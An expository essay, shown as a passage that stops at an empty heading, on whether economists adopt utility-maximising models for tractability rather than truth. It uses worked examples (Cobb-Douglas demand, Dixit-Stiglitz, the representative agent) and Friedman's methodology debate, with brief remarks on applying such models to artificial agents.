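# Whether economic models are chosen for tractability rather than truth, and what this means for modelling agents

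## What is a utility-maximising model, and what makes it tractable?

In a utility-maximising model, each agent picks the option it ranks highest from those available to it. Economists base many of their accounts of shopping, saving, hiring and investing on such models. Researchers now also apply them to artificial agents, which are software systems that choose actions in pursuit of a task. Few economists think that people literally solve a maximisation problem each time they make a choice. A common suspicion is that economists use these models for convenience, because they can solve them. This suspicion combines several claims, and separating them requires some definitions.

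### Preferences, utility and equilibrium

An agent's preferences are its ranking of the options. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone ranks three holiday destinations, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 500, because only the order matters. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, treat utility as a convenient way of writing preferences down, not as a quantity of pleasure. They regard the stronger claim, that the mind runs a maximising algorithm, as a strawman that only critics of rational choice attack. Economists usually make the as-if claim that people behave as though they were maximising utility, whatever goes on in their heads.

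When choices involve risk, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. This is because the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss is better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's expected utility to 5, which makes it the better option.

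In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the gaps between an agent's utilities from how she ranks gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with the three holidays. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, with the odds adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

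The method works only for an agent whose preferences over lotteries obey four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance.
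- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest of the lottery alone, never makes that lottery worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies all four axioms (together with a technical assumption about lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries) chooses as though maximising expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether any particular person or machine obeys the axioms. Philosophers have separate arguments that a rational agent ought to obey them, such as the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

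A budget constraint is the limit on what the agent can afford. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent has reason to change its choice, given what the others are doing. In a simple market, this means a price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. In a game, it usually means a Nash equilibrium, where every player does as well as possible given the others' choices. Blume and Easley point out that each player also holds correct beliefs about what the others will do.

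### One consumer, two goods

Suppose a consumer has 100 to spend on two goods and her utility is x^0.4 · y^0.6, where x and y are the amounts she buys. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Good x costs 2 a unit, and good y, which stands for everything else, costs 1.

At the best affordable combination, the last penny she spends on x must add as much utility as the last penny she spends on y. Otherwise she could move a penny from one to the other and do better. The extra utility per unit of money is 0.4u/(2x) for the first good and 0.6u/y for the second, where u is her total utility. Setting these equal shows that she spends on the two goods in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6, so 40 goes on x and 60 on y. At a price of 2, she buys 20 units of x. Amherst College's *The Cobb-Douglas Functions in Consumer Theory* derives the general formula, in which demand for x equals its exponent times income,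 divided by its price.

This function is very easy to use. If the price of x doubles to 4, she buys 10 units and still spends 40. If the price of y changes, she buys the same amount of x. Textbook writers like the function for this reason, and *12.4 Examples*, part of an open introductory text, recommends it as "very useful for computing examples and homework exercises". But using it means assuming that a consumer spends fixed shares of her income whatever happens to prices, which real shoppers may not do.

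The formula also makes demand easy to add up across people. A thousand identical consumers with 100 each spend a total of 40,000 on x. If sellers bring 20,000 units to market, the equilibrium price is 40,000 divided by 20,000, which is 2.

Now let the shop sell x only in packs of 12, still at 2 a unit. She cannot buy 20. The penny-shifting argument fails because she can no longer move a penny at a time, so the only safe method is to work out the utility of each possible purchase:

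| Packs of x | Units of x | Money left for y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 76 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 24 | 52 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 36 | 28 | 31.0 |

She buys two packs and spends 48, rather than the 40 the formula gives. As the price per unit rises from 2, she keeps buying 24 units until it reaches about 2.25, then buys only 12. Together, the thousand identical consumers want 24,000 units just below that price and 12,000 just above it, but the sellers have 20,000. The market clears only at the price where every consumer is indifferent between one pack and two, and only if two thirds of them buy two packs and the rest buy one.

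A minimum purchase causes a similar problem. If the shop refuses orders below 45 units, the consumer must either spend at least 90 on x or go without it. This utility function gives any combination with none of a good the value zero, so she spends 90 on x and lives on the remaining 10, which few people would do. The zero values did no harm while she could buy any amount she liked.

Researchers who study real purchases constantly meet these problems. *A Choice Model for Packaged Goods*, an article on how shoppers respond to package sizes, notes that when there are quantity discounts, the usual calculus condition may pick out the combination with the lowest utility. The modeller then has to evaluate the utility function directly, which takes a lot of computation when there are many products. Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, give the example of a household that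 chooses a home, a type of car and a yearly driving distance. Because the first two choices are all-or-nothing, there is no general formula for the household's demand, and modellers in practice shorten the list of options to keep the problem manageable.

The consumer maximised utility both when the goods were divisible and when they came in packs, but the modeller got a formula only in the first case. Much of the convenience that people attribute to utility maximisation comes from the assumptions around it, such as divisible goods and a well-behaved function. Conversely, Blume and Easley note that parts of the theory of market equilibrium still hold without complete or transitive preferences, which utility maximisation normally assumes.

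### Three kinds of tractability

Tractability is how easily the modeller can solve a model on paper, estimate it from data or run it on a computer. In *The Price of Virtue*, the historian of economics Béatrice Cherrier finds that economists use the word constantly but seldom define it, and she proposes distinguishing between these senses.

Theoretical tractability is ease of solution with pencil and paper. The demand formula above has it, and the version with packs has much less.

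Empirical tractability is ease of measurement. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, writing on taxation in 2012, wanted formulas for the best tax rate that contained only quantities a researcher could estimate, such as how strongly people's saving responds to taxes. Cherrier also discusses the macroeconomist Robert Hall, who wanted to measure how far firms' prices exceeded the cost of producing one more unit. To do so, he had to assume that productivity grew at a constant rate, although the evidence suggested it did not. The philosopher Frank Hindriks calls a premise like Hall's a tractability assumption, because nobody could have solved or measured the problem without it.

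A model is computationally tractable if a computer can solve it in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. In 1979 Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent explained that most applied work used linear models for technical, not theoretical, reasons, given the computers of the day. Economists already knew how to calculate the non-linear versions, but using them would have meant "only a much higher computer bill".

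The three kinds overlap. Economists favoured the Cobb-Douglas form for both production and consumption, partly because they could solve models that used it and partly because they could estimate its exponents from data. Tractability also depends on the available tools, so economists may routinely use models that were intractable for an earlier generation.

All three describe the modeller's difficulty. Computational hardness, by contrast, is how much computation the modelled agent would need to find its best choice. Cherrier notes that computer scientists have a settled definition of tractability. A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, and intractable if the number grows exponentially.

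A choice that is hard for an agent to make can be easy for an economist to model, and vice versa. A shopper choosing among 60 indivisible items has 2^60 possible baskets. If the value of each item may depend on which others she takes home, she might have to check them all, which would take about 36 years at a billion baskets a second. Yet a modeller can write "she picks the best basket she can afford" and prove in one line that she would choose the same basket if the shop withdrew a different one. Conversely, a trader who follows a simple rule of thumb has almost nothing to compute, but an economist who wants to know how ten thousand such traders will affect a price may find no solution on paper and have to simulate the market. Maximisation can therefore be too hard for real agents even if economists assume it because it makes their own work easier.

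### Three claims in one question

The accusation that economists choose these models for tractability rather than truth contains a historical claim about why economists adopted the models, and suggests an epistemic claim that the evidence does not support them. When the discussion turns to artificial agents, people often also conclude that models built for the convenience of researchers studying humans will fail for new kinds of agent.

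Decent testimony supports some version of the historical claim. In *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?*, Tyler Cowen (2001) describes how labour economists use expected utility theory to model how much a worker decides to shirk, given the chance of getting caught and fired. Most of them, he reports, do not believe the theory describes people correctly. They keep it because it is the most tractable approach available and because they think its failings make little difference to decisions about shirking. Such a preference need not be laziness. According to Blume and Easley, an economist who wants to explain a whole market needs a simple account of each person in it, because a complicated one may produce a market model that nobody can solve.

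Even if the historical claim is entirely right, it does not follow that the models are wrong, as the packs of 12 show. An economist assumes that goods are divisible purely because the algebra is easier. For the consumer with 100 to spend, the formula predicts 20 units and she buys 24, a fifth more. For a buyer with the same tastes and 10,000 to spend, it predicts 2,000 units and the buyer takes 167 packs, or 2,004 units, a difference of one part in 500. The assumption is false in both cases and made for the same reason, but it matters much less in the second, and research into the economist's motives would not have revealed that. The point also holds for actual purchasing data. In *Modeling Indivisible Demand*, a study of the same packaging problem, the distortion is a worry mainly where people buy small amounts.

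The historical claim affects whether the models' long survival is a reason to trust them. It would be if economists had kept the models because rivals repeatedly failed tests. If they kept them because the rivals were harder to solve, survival is little evidence for or against the models' accuracy, and anyone who wants to show that they are false still has to find the errors.

Applying a model to a new kind of agent needs separate evidence, because the grounds for the model may depend on the kind of agent it describes. Blume and Easley think it reasonable to assume that traders in financial markets handle probabilities consistently, because they suppose that traders who do not will lose money and leave, or will be too few to move prices. They treat this as an empirical claim to be tested against market data. If it holds, it supports the model for traders who bear their own losses. A trading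 program whose owner tops up its account after every bad month is not forced out by its losses, so it may stay in the market even if it handles probabilities inconsistently.

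## Did economists adopt these models because they are tractable?

Economists have long been open about the convenience of their assumptions. In 1932 Joan Robinson, a young Cambridge theorist finishing a book on imperfect competition, wrote that economists should ask whether a set of assumptions is tractable and whether it corresponds to the real world. She thought that manageable assumptions were likely to be unrealistic, and that temperament decided which kind an economist chose. "Optimistic" English economists like her chose manageable assumptions, while "pessimistic" Continental ones chose realistic ones. Cherrier, who retells the episode, adds that Robinson hoped better techniques would ease the trade-off, and that she later turned against her early approach.

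Some of Robinson's contemporaries doubted that the trade-off between realism and tractability was so stark. Ronald Coase opened his 1937 article on why firms exist by quoting her, then offered a definition of the firm that he called both realistic and tractable. The Australian economist Ronald Walker wrote in 1943 that economists could have handled realistic assumptions perfectly well, but avoided them because those assumptions would destroy established theories. If Walker was right, economists sometimes used "intractable" as an excuse, so their accounts of their own motives need some checking.

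### Later testimony

Economists who admit to choosing for convenience often mean different parts of a model. In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a 1978 conference paper published in 1979, Lucas and Sargent were defending linear equations, which they obtained by giving each agent a quadratic objective. Suppose a firm has to fix its output before it knows demand, and its loss is the square of the gap between the two. Its best output is 100 if demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and still 100 if demand is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The firm needs to know only the average, which gives the modeller a simple decision rule.

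Cautious people do respond to the spread of outcomes, and Lucas and Sargent conceded that linear models offer no way to detect this. They saw "no issue of principle" in the choice of function, but they listed the assumption that agents act in their own interests as one of the two basic postulates of classical economics, alongside market clearing.

James Tobin complained about the same layer of simplification in 1986. He said that macroeconomists insisted on deriving everything from individual optimisation and then simplified that optimisation "in the interest of analytic tractability", with equations that were linear by convention. Richard Lipsey wrote in 2001 that economists often prefer "elegant error" to "messy truth", and that macroeconomists assumed competitive labour markets because the assumption was tractable, not because it was right. Lipsey was not neutral, since he had helped to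 develop a rival to one of the models he was assessing, and the rival had won much less recognition.

In *How I Work*, Paul Krugman (1993) called maximisation "a ludicrous concept" in the light of cognitive psychology and wrote that all economic models involve "silly assumptions". He thought economists make these assumptions because they seem to produce helpful metaphors for real events. He blamed tractability more directly for a gap in trade theory. Critics had said for decades that countries might trade because large-scale production is cheaper, even if neither country has a natural advantage. Krugman wrote that trade theorists had left this out because they thought it too hard to model, not because of any evidence. He was describing other people's motives in an essay about his own success, but the long neglect of a familiar idea is at least consistent with his account.

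Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's *The Seven Properties of Good Models* (2008) lists parsimony, tractability, conceptual insightfulness, generalisability, falsifiability, empirical consistency and predictive precision. They thought that assuming optimisation tends to give a model the first four, and that economists undervalue precise prediction because people "celebrate the things they do best". The essay is advice, not a survey of the profession, but it suggests why maximisation might appeal to someone who cares about more than ease of solution.

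Cherrier also looked for the words themselves. She searched economics articles in JSTOR, a digital archive of academic journals, for "tractable", "intractable" and "tractability":

| Decade | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| 1930s | 40 |
| 1940s | 75 |
| 1950s | 150 |
| 1960s | 300 |
| 1970s | 800 |
| 1980s | more than 1,500 |

The phrases "analytic tractability" and "analytical tractability" did not appear in the 1960s, but appeared 49 times in the 1980s and 84 times in the 1990s. These are absolute counts, so some of the rise reflects the growth of the literature. In the early decades, economists also used "intractable" to describe problems unrelated to solving equations, such as war mobilisation or unemployment. The search also misses economists who wrote "convenient" or "for simplicity", or who simplified without comment. Economists evidently became more used to discussing tractability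 as a property of models, but the counts don't show how often they chose a model because it was tractable.

### The Dixit-Stiglitz model

A single well-documented case is more informative. Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, modelled markets in which many firms each sell their own version of a product, as restaurants do. Each firm has some power over its price, but its customers can buy from another firm. Every new variety costs money to set up, so Dixit and Stiglitz asked whether a market would supply too many varieties or too few.

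Robinson and the American economist Edward Chamberlin had proposed theories of such markets in 1933, but by the mid-1960s most leading economists thought that project had failed. Brakman and Heijdra (2004), in *The Monopolistic Competition Revolution in Retrospect*, say that economists had rejected Chamberlin's ideas less than his modelling approach, which they found unworkable. They say the 1977 version succeeded because it captured those ideas and was relatively easy to work with. This is about as close as the history of economics comes to a controlled comparison, because the ideas were similar both times but only the second model was tractable. However, Brakman and Heijdra note that the timing also differed. The earlier theory competed for attention with the Great Depression and Keynes, whereas the later one appeared when oil cartels and inflation had shaken economists' faith in perfect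 competition.

The model owes its convenience to several simplifications:

- Any two varieties are equally good substitutes. An Italian restaurant competes as closely with a sushi bar as with the Italian restaurant next door. Dixit and Stiglitz called this kind of symmetry "a restrictive assumption".
- Every firm has the same costs, namely a set-up cost and a constant cost for each unit it makes.
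- The elasticity of substitution, s, is constant. If the price of one variety rises by 1% relative to another, consumers cut their relative purchases of it by about s%, however much they were buying.
- Each firm ignores its own effect on the general price level of the group, which is small when there are many firms.
- New firms enter until the last one only just breaks even.
- A single set of preferences represents all consumers, so the distribution of income drops out.

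The utility function is (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + ...)^(1/ρ), where the x's are the amounts of each variety and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity s equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.8 gives s = 5.

A consumer with this utility function buys k·p^(−s) units from a firm that charges p. The number k depends on total spending on the group and on the group's general price level, and the firm takes both as given. If each unit costs c to make, the firm's profit before set-up costs is (p − c)·k·p^(−s). At the most profitable price, a small change in p leaves profit unchanged:

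k·p^(−s) − s(p − c)·k·p^(−s−1) = 0

Dividing through by k·p^(−s−1) leaves p = s(p − c), and therefore

p = s/(s − 1) × c

With s = 5, a firm charges 5/4 of the cost of producing one more unit, a mark-up of 25%. If that cost is 8, it charges 10.

Each firm's output and the number of firms are almost as easy to work out. If setting up costs 1,000, a firm that earns 2 on each unit breaks even at 500 units. When consumers spend 500,000 on the group, there is room for 100 such firms. When they spend twice as much, there is room for 200, and each still charges 10 and sells 500 units. So an economist can't use this version of the model to find out whether new competitors squeeze margins, because the constant elasticity keeps margins the same however many firms enter.

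The assumptions do more harm in markets with few firms. Suppose a firm does take account of its effect on the group's price level, while its rivals hold their prices and total spending on the group is fixed. With n identical firms, the elasticity of its demand becomes s − (s − 1)/n. With 100 firms this is 4.96 instead of 5, and the mark-up is 25.3%. With four firms it is 4, and the mark-up is 33%. Ignoring the effect is harmless for a city's restaurants but would mislead someone studying four airlines on one route. Cherrier notes that the model also doesn't help explain strategic behaviour, such as price discrimination or a firm committing to a course of action to influence its rivals.

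One of the paper's main findings also depends on the convenient assumption of a constant elasticity. Under that assumption, the market supplies exactly as many varieties as a planner would choose if every firm had to cover its costs. Dixit and Stiglitz found this "rather surprising", and then studied a variable elasticity in the next part of the paper. To keep that version manageable, they simplified how consumers divide their money between the group and everything else.

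Later economists mostly kept the constant elasticity. Thisse and Ushchev (2016) report that many scholars regard the constant-elasticity model as virtually the only model of monopolistic competition. Thisse and Ushchev attribute its success partly to the lack of a model of a whole economy in which a few large firms react to each other.

Yet economists had some reason to think the model was more realistic. Stiglitz argues in *Monopolistic Competition, the Dixit-Stiglitz Model* that almost every firm would lose only some of its customers if it raised its price, whereas in the standard competitive model it would lose them all. Krugman similarly defended the trade theory he built on Dixit and Stiglitz's work, saying that it involved many small falsehoods but avoided the big ones of constant returns and perfect competition.

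### How a simplification became a norm

Exponential discounting reduces the weight on a benefit by the same percentage for each further year of delay. At 5% a year, utility a year away counts for about 95% as much as utility now, and utility two years away for about 90%. Economists usually trace the modern theory to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet 2021) shows that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility.

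He wanted to measure how much utility people get from extra income. Ordinary shopping choices show only which bundles of goods a person prefers, so he imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over several years, with interest on whatever she has not yet spent. If she maximises the discounted total of her utility, she will spend at a steady rate when the interest rate equals her discount rate. An experimenter could therefore find her discount rate by varying the interest rate until her spending is steady.

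If the experimenter then raises the interest rate two percentage points above her discount rate, she will put off some spending, enough that the value to her of an extra unit of money falls by 2% a year. If her spending rises from 100 to 110 over ten years, an extra unit is worth about 18% less to her at 110 than at 100. The experimenter can trace out her utility function by following her spending. But this requires a regular discount rate. If her discount rate drifted in some unknown way, the same spending record would fit many different utility functions.

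The constant rate was therefore a tractability assumption, made mostly for measurement. Samuelson said he adopted it "for simplicity". He also wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum at all, and that the "serious limitations" of his analysis almost certainly undermined it even as theory.

He mentioned, as a minor point, that his imaginary spender would never want to revise her plan. Later economists gave this much more weight. Suppose someone would rather have 1,100 in six years than 1,000 in five, but after five years takes the 1,000 immediately. She has reversed her plan although only the date has changed. Someone who discounts exponentially never does this. Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, included a condition called stationarity among their axioms for choice over time, which requires that delaying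 two dated rewards by the same amount not change which one the agent prefers. By 2008 Gabaix and Laibson were arguing against colleagues who wanted dynamic consistency, the property of sticking to one's plans, to be part of the definition of an economic model. Exponential discounting is also standard in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards.

Economists first adopted a constant discount rate because it was convenient, but it later gained prestige because of an argument about consistency that Samuelson had noticed but barely used. That argument doesn't show that people discount at a constant rate.

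### One consumer in place of millions

Macroeconomists have often gone further than assuming that everyone has similar preferences, and treated all consumers in an economy as a single utility maximiser, the representative agent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this agent "deserves a decent burial".

One of his objections is that a representative agent who fits the group today may not fit it after a change in policy. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an income of 100, and Ann spends 80% of hers on food while Bob spends 20% of his. Together they spend 100 on food, so a single consumer who has 200 and spends half of it on food matches their combined spending. The government then moves 50 from Bob to Ann. She now spends 120 on food and he spends 10, which is 130 in total. The representative agent still has 200 and still spends 100 on food,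 because the model doesn't include who has the money.

His most striking objection is that the representative agent can prefer one situation to another when every person it represents has the opposite preference. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984, with two people who receive fixed shares of total income. The representative agent always buys exactly what the two people buy between them, so no record of total purchases would reveal a problem. But it ranks two combinations of prices and incomes in the opposite order from both of them. Economists construct the agent's preferences to reproduce total purchases, which doesn't guarantee that those preferences track anyone's wellbeing. A government that used the model to choose between the two situations could make everybody worse off.

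Kirman argued that convenience does not fully explain why economists use a representative agent. They wanted to derive the economy's behaviour from individuals who maximise utility, and they wanted a single, stable equilibrium so that they could say what a policy would change. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel proved that the usual assumptions about individuals do not guarantee such an equilibrium. Even if every consumer maximises utility, the group may choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x. Economists avoided this difficulty by treating the whole economy as one person.

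Kirman's explanation and the tractability explanation are closer than he suggests, since a model with several equilibria is also harder to use. But his also explains why macroeconomists wanted a maximiser in the model at all, which ease of use alone does not. Jackson and Yariv later strengthened his case in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, where they proved that a representative agent with the same general kind of preferences as the population exists only under strong restrictions. One is that each person's utility rises in a straight line with what she receives, which rules out the ordinary idea that extra consumption is worth less to people who already have plenty.

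### Tractability traps

Robinson expected economists to drop their convenient assumptions as techniques improved. Cherrier calls it a "tractability trap" when they don't, and an assumption meant to be temporary becomes a convention of the field. The representative agent made it possible to solve macroeconomic models with rational expectations, in which people forecast as well as their information allows. But economists who used those models couldn't study how a recession affects rich and poor households differently.

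Krugman's essay suggests how economists might get stuck with silly assumptions. They have made some of these assumptions so often, he wrote, that they "come to seem natural". A theorist who wants to publish safely can add a mathematically difficult extension to a familiar model, because no referee will find its assumptions strange. Someone who starts from new assumptions can expect ridicule, even if those assumptions are no sillier than the old ones. A shortage of alternatives can also keep a model in use. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez said this was why a well-known model persisted even though they thought its conclusion, that the best tax on capital is zero, was unrealistic.

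Cherrier offers tractability traps as a hypothesis for historians to investigate, and most of her evidence consists of remarks by economists, several of whom were promoting alternatives. Long use of an assumption doesn't establish a trap, since economists may keep it because it works. Stronger evidence would be an assumption that economists kept after the difficulty that had justified it was gone. Constant elasticity comes close, because the original 1977 paper already included a version of the model without it.

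Economists also sometimes move beyond simple, tractable models. *In Honor of Paul Krugman*, a tribute to his work, describes how other economists usually objected that one of his small models left too much out, and then large numbers of them set about generalising it. Whether cheaper computing has helped economists move beyond other tractable models is a separate question.

### Other reasons for the same models

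Economists have sometimes chosen maximisation even when it made their models harder to work with, so ease was not their only concern. Before the 1970s, large macroeconomic models often relied on rules of thumb, such as a fixed relation between income and consumption, which a modeller can write down without solving anyone's decision problem. Lucas and Sargent wanted to replace these rules with the choices of optimising agents. Cherrier cites research by the historian Francesco Sergi which found that the move to rational expectations at first made macroeconomic models harder to estimate, but the reformers went ahead anyway.

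Lucas and Sargent adopted these models partly because of the older models' record. In the late 1960s, the older models had implied that the United States could hold unemployment at 4% with inflation of 4%. Inflation rose in the 1970s, but unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent also valued the discipline of requiring every model to meet the same postulates. Cowen reports that this attitude is common among macroeconomists, most of whom don't believe that expectations are literally rational. They worry that a theorist who is free to attribute any mistake to anyone can explain anything. The desire for discipline therefore explains why macroeconomists insisted on maximising agents better than tractability does, though tractability explains more about why they gave those agents quadratic objectives and identical tastes.

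Normative appeal may also help explain why economists adopted expected utility and exponential discounting. Many theorists think that people ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility even if they don't, and consultants use the theory to advise companies on investment and insurance. But normative appeal can't explain why economists assume a constant elasticity of substitution, since nobody thinks that rationality requires one.

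Other economists value a single method that works across many fields. Gary Becker used utility functions and constraints to study the family, including the division of housework and the effects of welfare policy. This versatility is a reason to keep utility maximisation in general, but it is hard to separate from tractability, because a model that is easy to use is also easy to apply to a new field. The Dixit-Stiglitz model spread to trade, growth, economic geography and macroeconomics. Dixit later said that he and Stiglitz had not realised it would have so many uses, while Stiglitz recalled having some of them in mind, so only Stiglitz may have intended the model to be versatile.

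Cowen describes a case in which tractability does seem to explain what economists do. When a shopper's choices look inconsistent, economists can defend the theory by redescribing them, for instance by saying that her tastes changed. They could defend expected utility in the same way, by saying that someone who pays too much for a tiny chance of a million is also buying the pleasure of hope. But then the outcome itself depends on its probability, and the mathematics becomes unmanageable. According to Cowen, economists tolerate such redescriptions for choices without risk, where they cause few technical problems. For risky choices, economists would rather admit that the evidence contradicts the theory and keep using it.

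The most direct challenge to the tractability thesis comes from the philosopher Gibbard and the economist Varian, in *Economic Models* (1978). If economists only wanted the closest approximation they could solve, their models should become more complicated as techniques improve. Gibbard and Varian thought this sometimes happened but was "by no means the rule". In their view, economists often built a new, simple model around a feature they could have added to an existing one.

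Some economic models have been compared to caricatures, which exaggerate one feature to make it easier to see. Michael Spence wanted to know whether people might go to college partly to prove to employers that they are capable. He began with a model in which education has no effect on how well people work. He did not believe this, or think it was the closest approximation that such a simple model could give. But with the effect set to zero, any reward for a degree in the model must come from what the degree reveals about the worker. The model is not much harder to solve if college also makes people slightly more productive, so tractability is a poor explanation for why he left that effect out.

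Gibbard and Varian relied on their knowledge of the field and a few examples, not a count of models, so they don't show how common caricature is. They do show that an economist may choose a simple model when a more realistic one is within reach. The natural way to check an approximation is to ask how far its assumptions are from the truth, but for a caricature, Gibbard and Varian recommended modelling the same feature in several different ways and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

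## Does successful prediction excuse false assumptions?

Economists who defend a convenient but false assumption often rely on Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Some of his colleagues had asked businesspeople how they set prices, and many answered that they added a margin to average cost. In textbooks, a profit-maximising firm instead expands until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Friedman didn't think the answers counted against the textbooks. He compared surveying businesspeople in this way to testing theories of longevity by asking very old people how they had lived so long.

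### Friedman's argument

His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict some class of phenomena accurately enough for the use in hand.
2. Every theory leaves out or misdescribes part of the world, so a false description is not in itself a fault.
3. Economists can find out whether a particular falsehood matters only by comparing the theory's predictions with events, and with the predictions of its rivals.
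4. The hypothesis that firms maximise their expected returns has often faced such comparisons and has repeatedly survived them.
5. Therefore economists may use the hypothesis, even though managers don't make the calculations it describes.

Hoover (2004) points out in *Milton Friedman's Stance* that Friedman used "prediction" to mean any inference from what people have observed to what they haven't. An economist who works out what must have happened to wages in the 1890s before checking the archives is making a prediction in this sense.

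Friedman illustrated the test with falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls about 16t² feet in t seconds, so a 64-foot drop takes two seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as the formula predicts, although the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. A feather takes far longer in the same air. Whether 15 is close enough to zero depends on what is falling and how accurate the answer needs to be, and the way to find out is to try the formula.

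Friedman then suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each one tried to get as much sunlight as it could, given the positions of its neighbours. This correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves can't think or move around, but the hypothesis is only about where they are. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. Friedman argued that firms, too, behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and had worked out the most profitable output.

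The claim about the hypothesis's record is the least well supported. Friedman admitted that the evidence was "extremely hard to document" because it was scattered across studies of particular problems. He also treated the hypothesis's long use, and the lack of a widely accepted rival, as strong indirect evidence. That evidence is weaker if rivals failed to gain acceptance merely because they were harder to solve. Friedman also did not always apply his own test. The philosopher Mäki notes in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman criticised Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition because its supporters wanted more realistic assumptions, without showing that it predicted worse.

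### What makes an assumption unrealistic?

Friedman used the word "unrealistic" for different kinds of fault. He argued that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes. Since nobody wants such a theory, he thought that critics of maximisation had no principled way to decide how much realism to demand. Mäki replies that this confuses leaving things out with getting things wrong. An economist who leaves out the traders' eye colour has said nothing false about them, but one who says that they maximise their returns when they don't has made a false claim.

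Mäki also thinks the comparison with falling bodies fails. A physicist assumes a vacuum to set aside air resistance and isolate gravity, the cause the formula describes. (The philosopher Alan Musgrave would rephrase the assumption as a claim that air resistance is negligible.) But an economist who assumes profit maximisation is assuming the main cause in the theory. The counterpart of the vacuum would be an assumption that no other motive, such as fairness or reputation, has any effect. That could be false even if firms still pursued profit, just as gravity still acts on a feather slowed by air. If firms didn't pursue profit at all, the better comparison would be with a world without gravity.

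Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, makes a related distinction between idealising a real cause and substituting an unreal one. The vacuum formula idealises, so physicists can improve it by adding friction. The leaf hypothesis can't be refined in this way because it replaces the real process entirely with deliberation. He puts the assumption that managers calculate in the same category. Such substitutions can still work. For example, the designers of the first atomic bombs relied on a model of the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, although a nucleus consists of separate particles.

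### Was Friedman an instrumentalist?

Most readers have taken Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who judges a model by its predictions and not by the truth of its assumptions. Mäki thinks Friedman's essay is too inconsistent for any such label. He finds two uses of "as if" in it. Friedman writes that a ball falls as if gravity, which is a real force, were the only force acting on it, but also that leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight, which they are not. A realist can accept the first kind of claim, and Mäki builds a realist version of the essay around it. To do this he has to discard the passage about the leaves, and he admits that he is partly rewriting Friedman.

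Hoover's case rests on how Friedman worked. In 1963, Friedman and his co-author Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the quantity of money have a large influence on booms and slumps. They said they wouldn't believe a pin theory of the business cycle even if the production of dressmakers' pins also rose and fell ahead of general business, with equally impressive correlations. Pins are a trifling part of the economy, and they could think of no way for pin production to affect the rest of it. Hoover concludes that Friedman was a causal realist, someone who wants to discover the true mechanisms behind what we observe.

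The essay itself fits this reading less well. Friedman preferred the biological explanation of where leaves grow to his own fanciful one, which Hoover takes to show an interest in mechanisms. But Friedman wrote that he preferred it because it belonged to a more general theory, not because its assumptions were more realistic. An instrumentalist could give the same reason, since a more general theory predicts more.

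Hoyningen-Huene thinks the whole dispute is misguided. He traces the essay to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", which are deliberately one-sided pictures of things like a perfectly competitive market. Friedman had probably met the idea in a Chicago seminar in the 1930s. Hoyningen-Huene thinks economists can use ideal types without deciding whether scientific theories in general describe reality, just as physicists can use the liquid-drop model. However, *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53* (Galbács, 2019) uses the same Weberian framework to defend the instrumentalist reading. Friedman did not settle the dispute himself, because he made it a policy never to reply to critiques of the essay.

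Whatever Friedman believed, the pin example is a problem for his argument, because the imaginary pin theory would have matched the record as well as the monetary one. An instrumentalist could reply that the pin theory would fail a new test, since little would happen if the government ordered a billion extra pins. That is surely right, but Friedman and Schwartz rejected the theory without running the test.

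### Does competition leave only maximisers?

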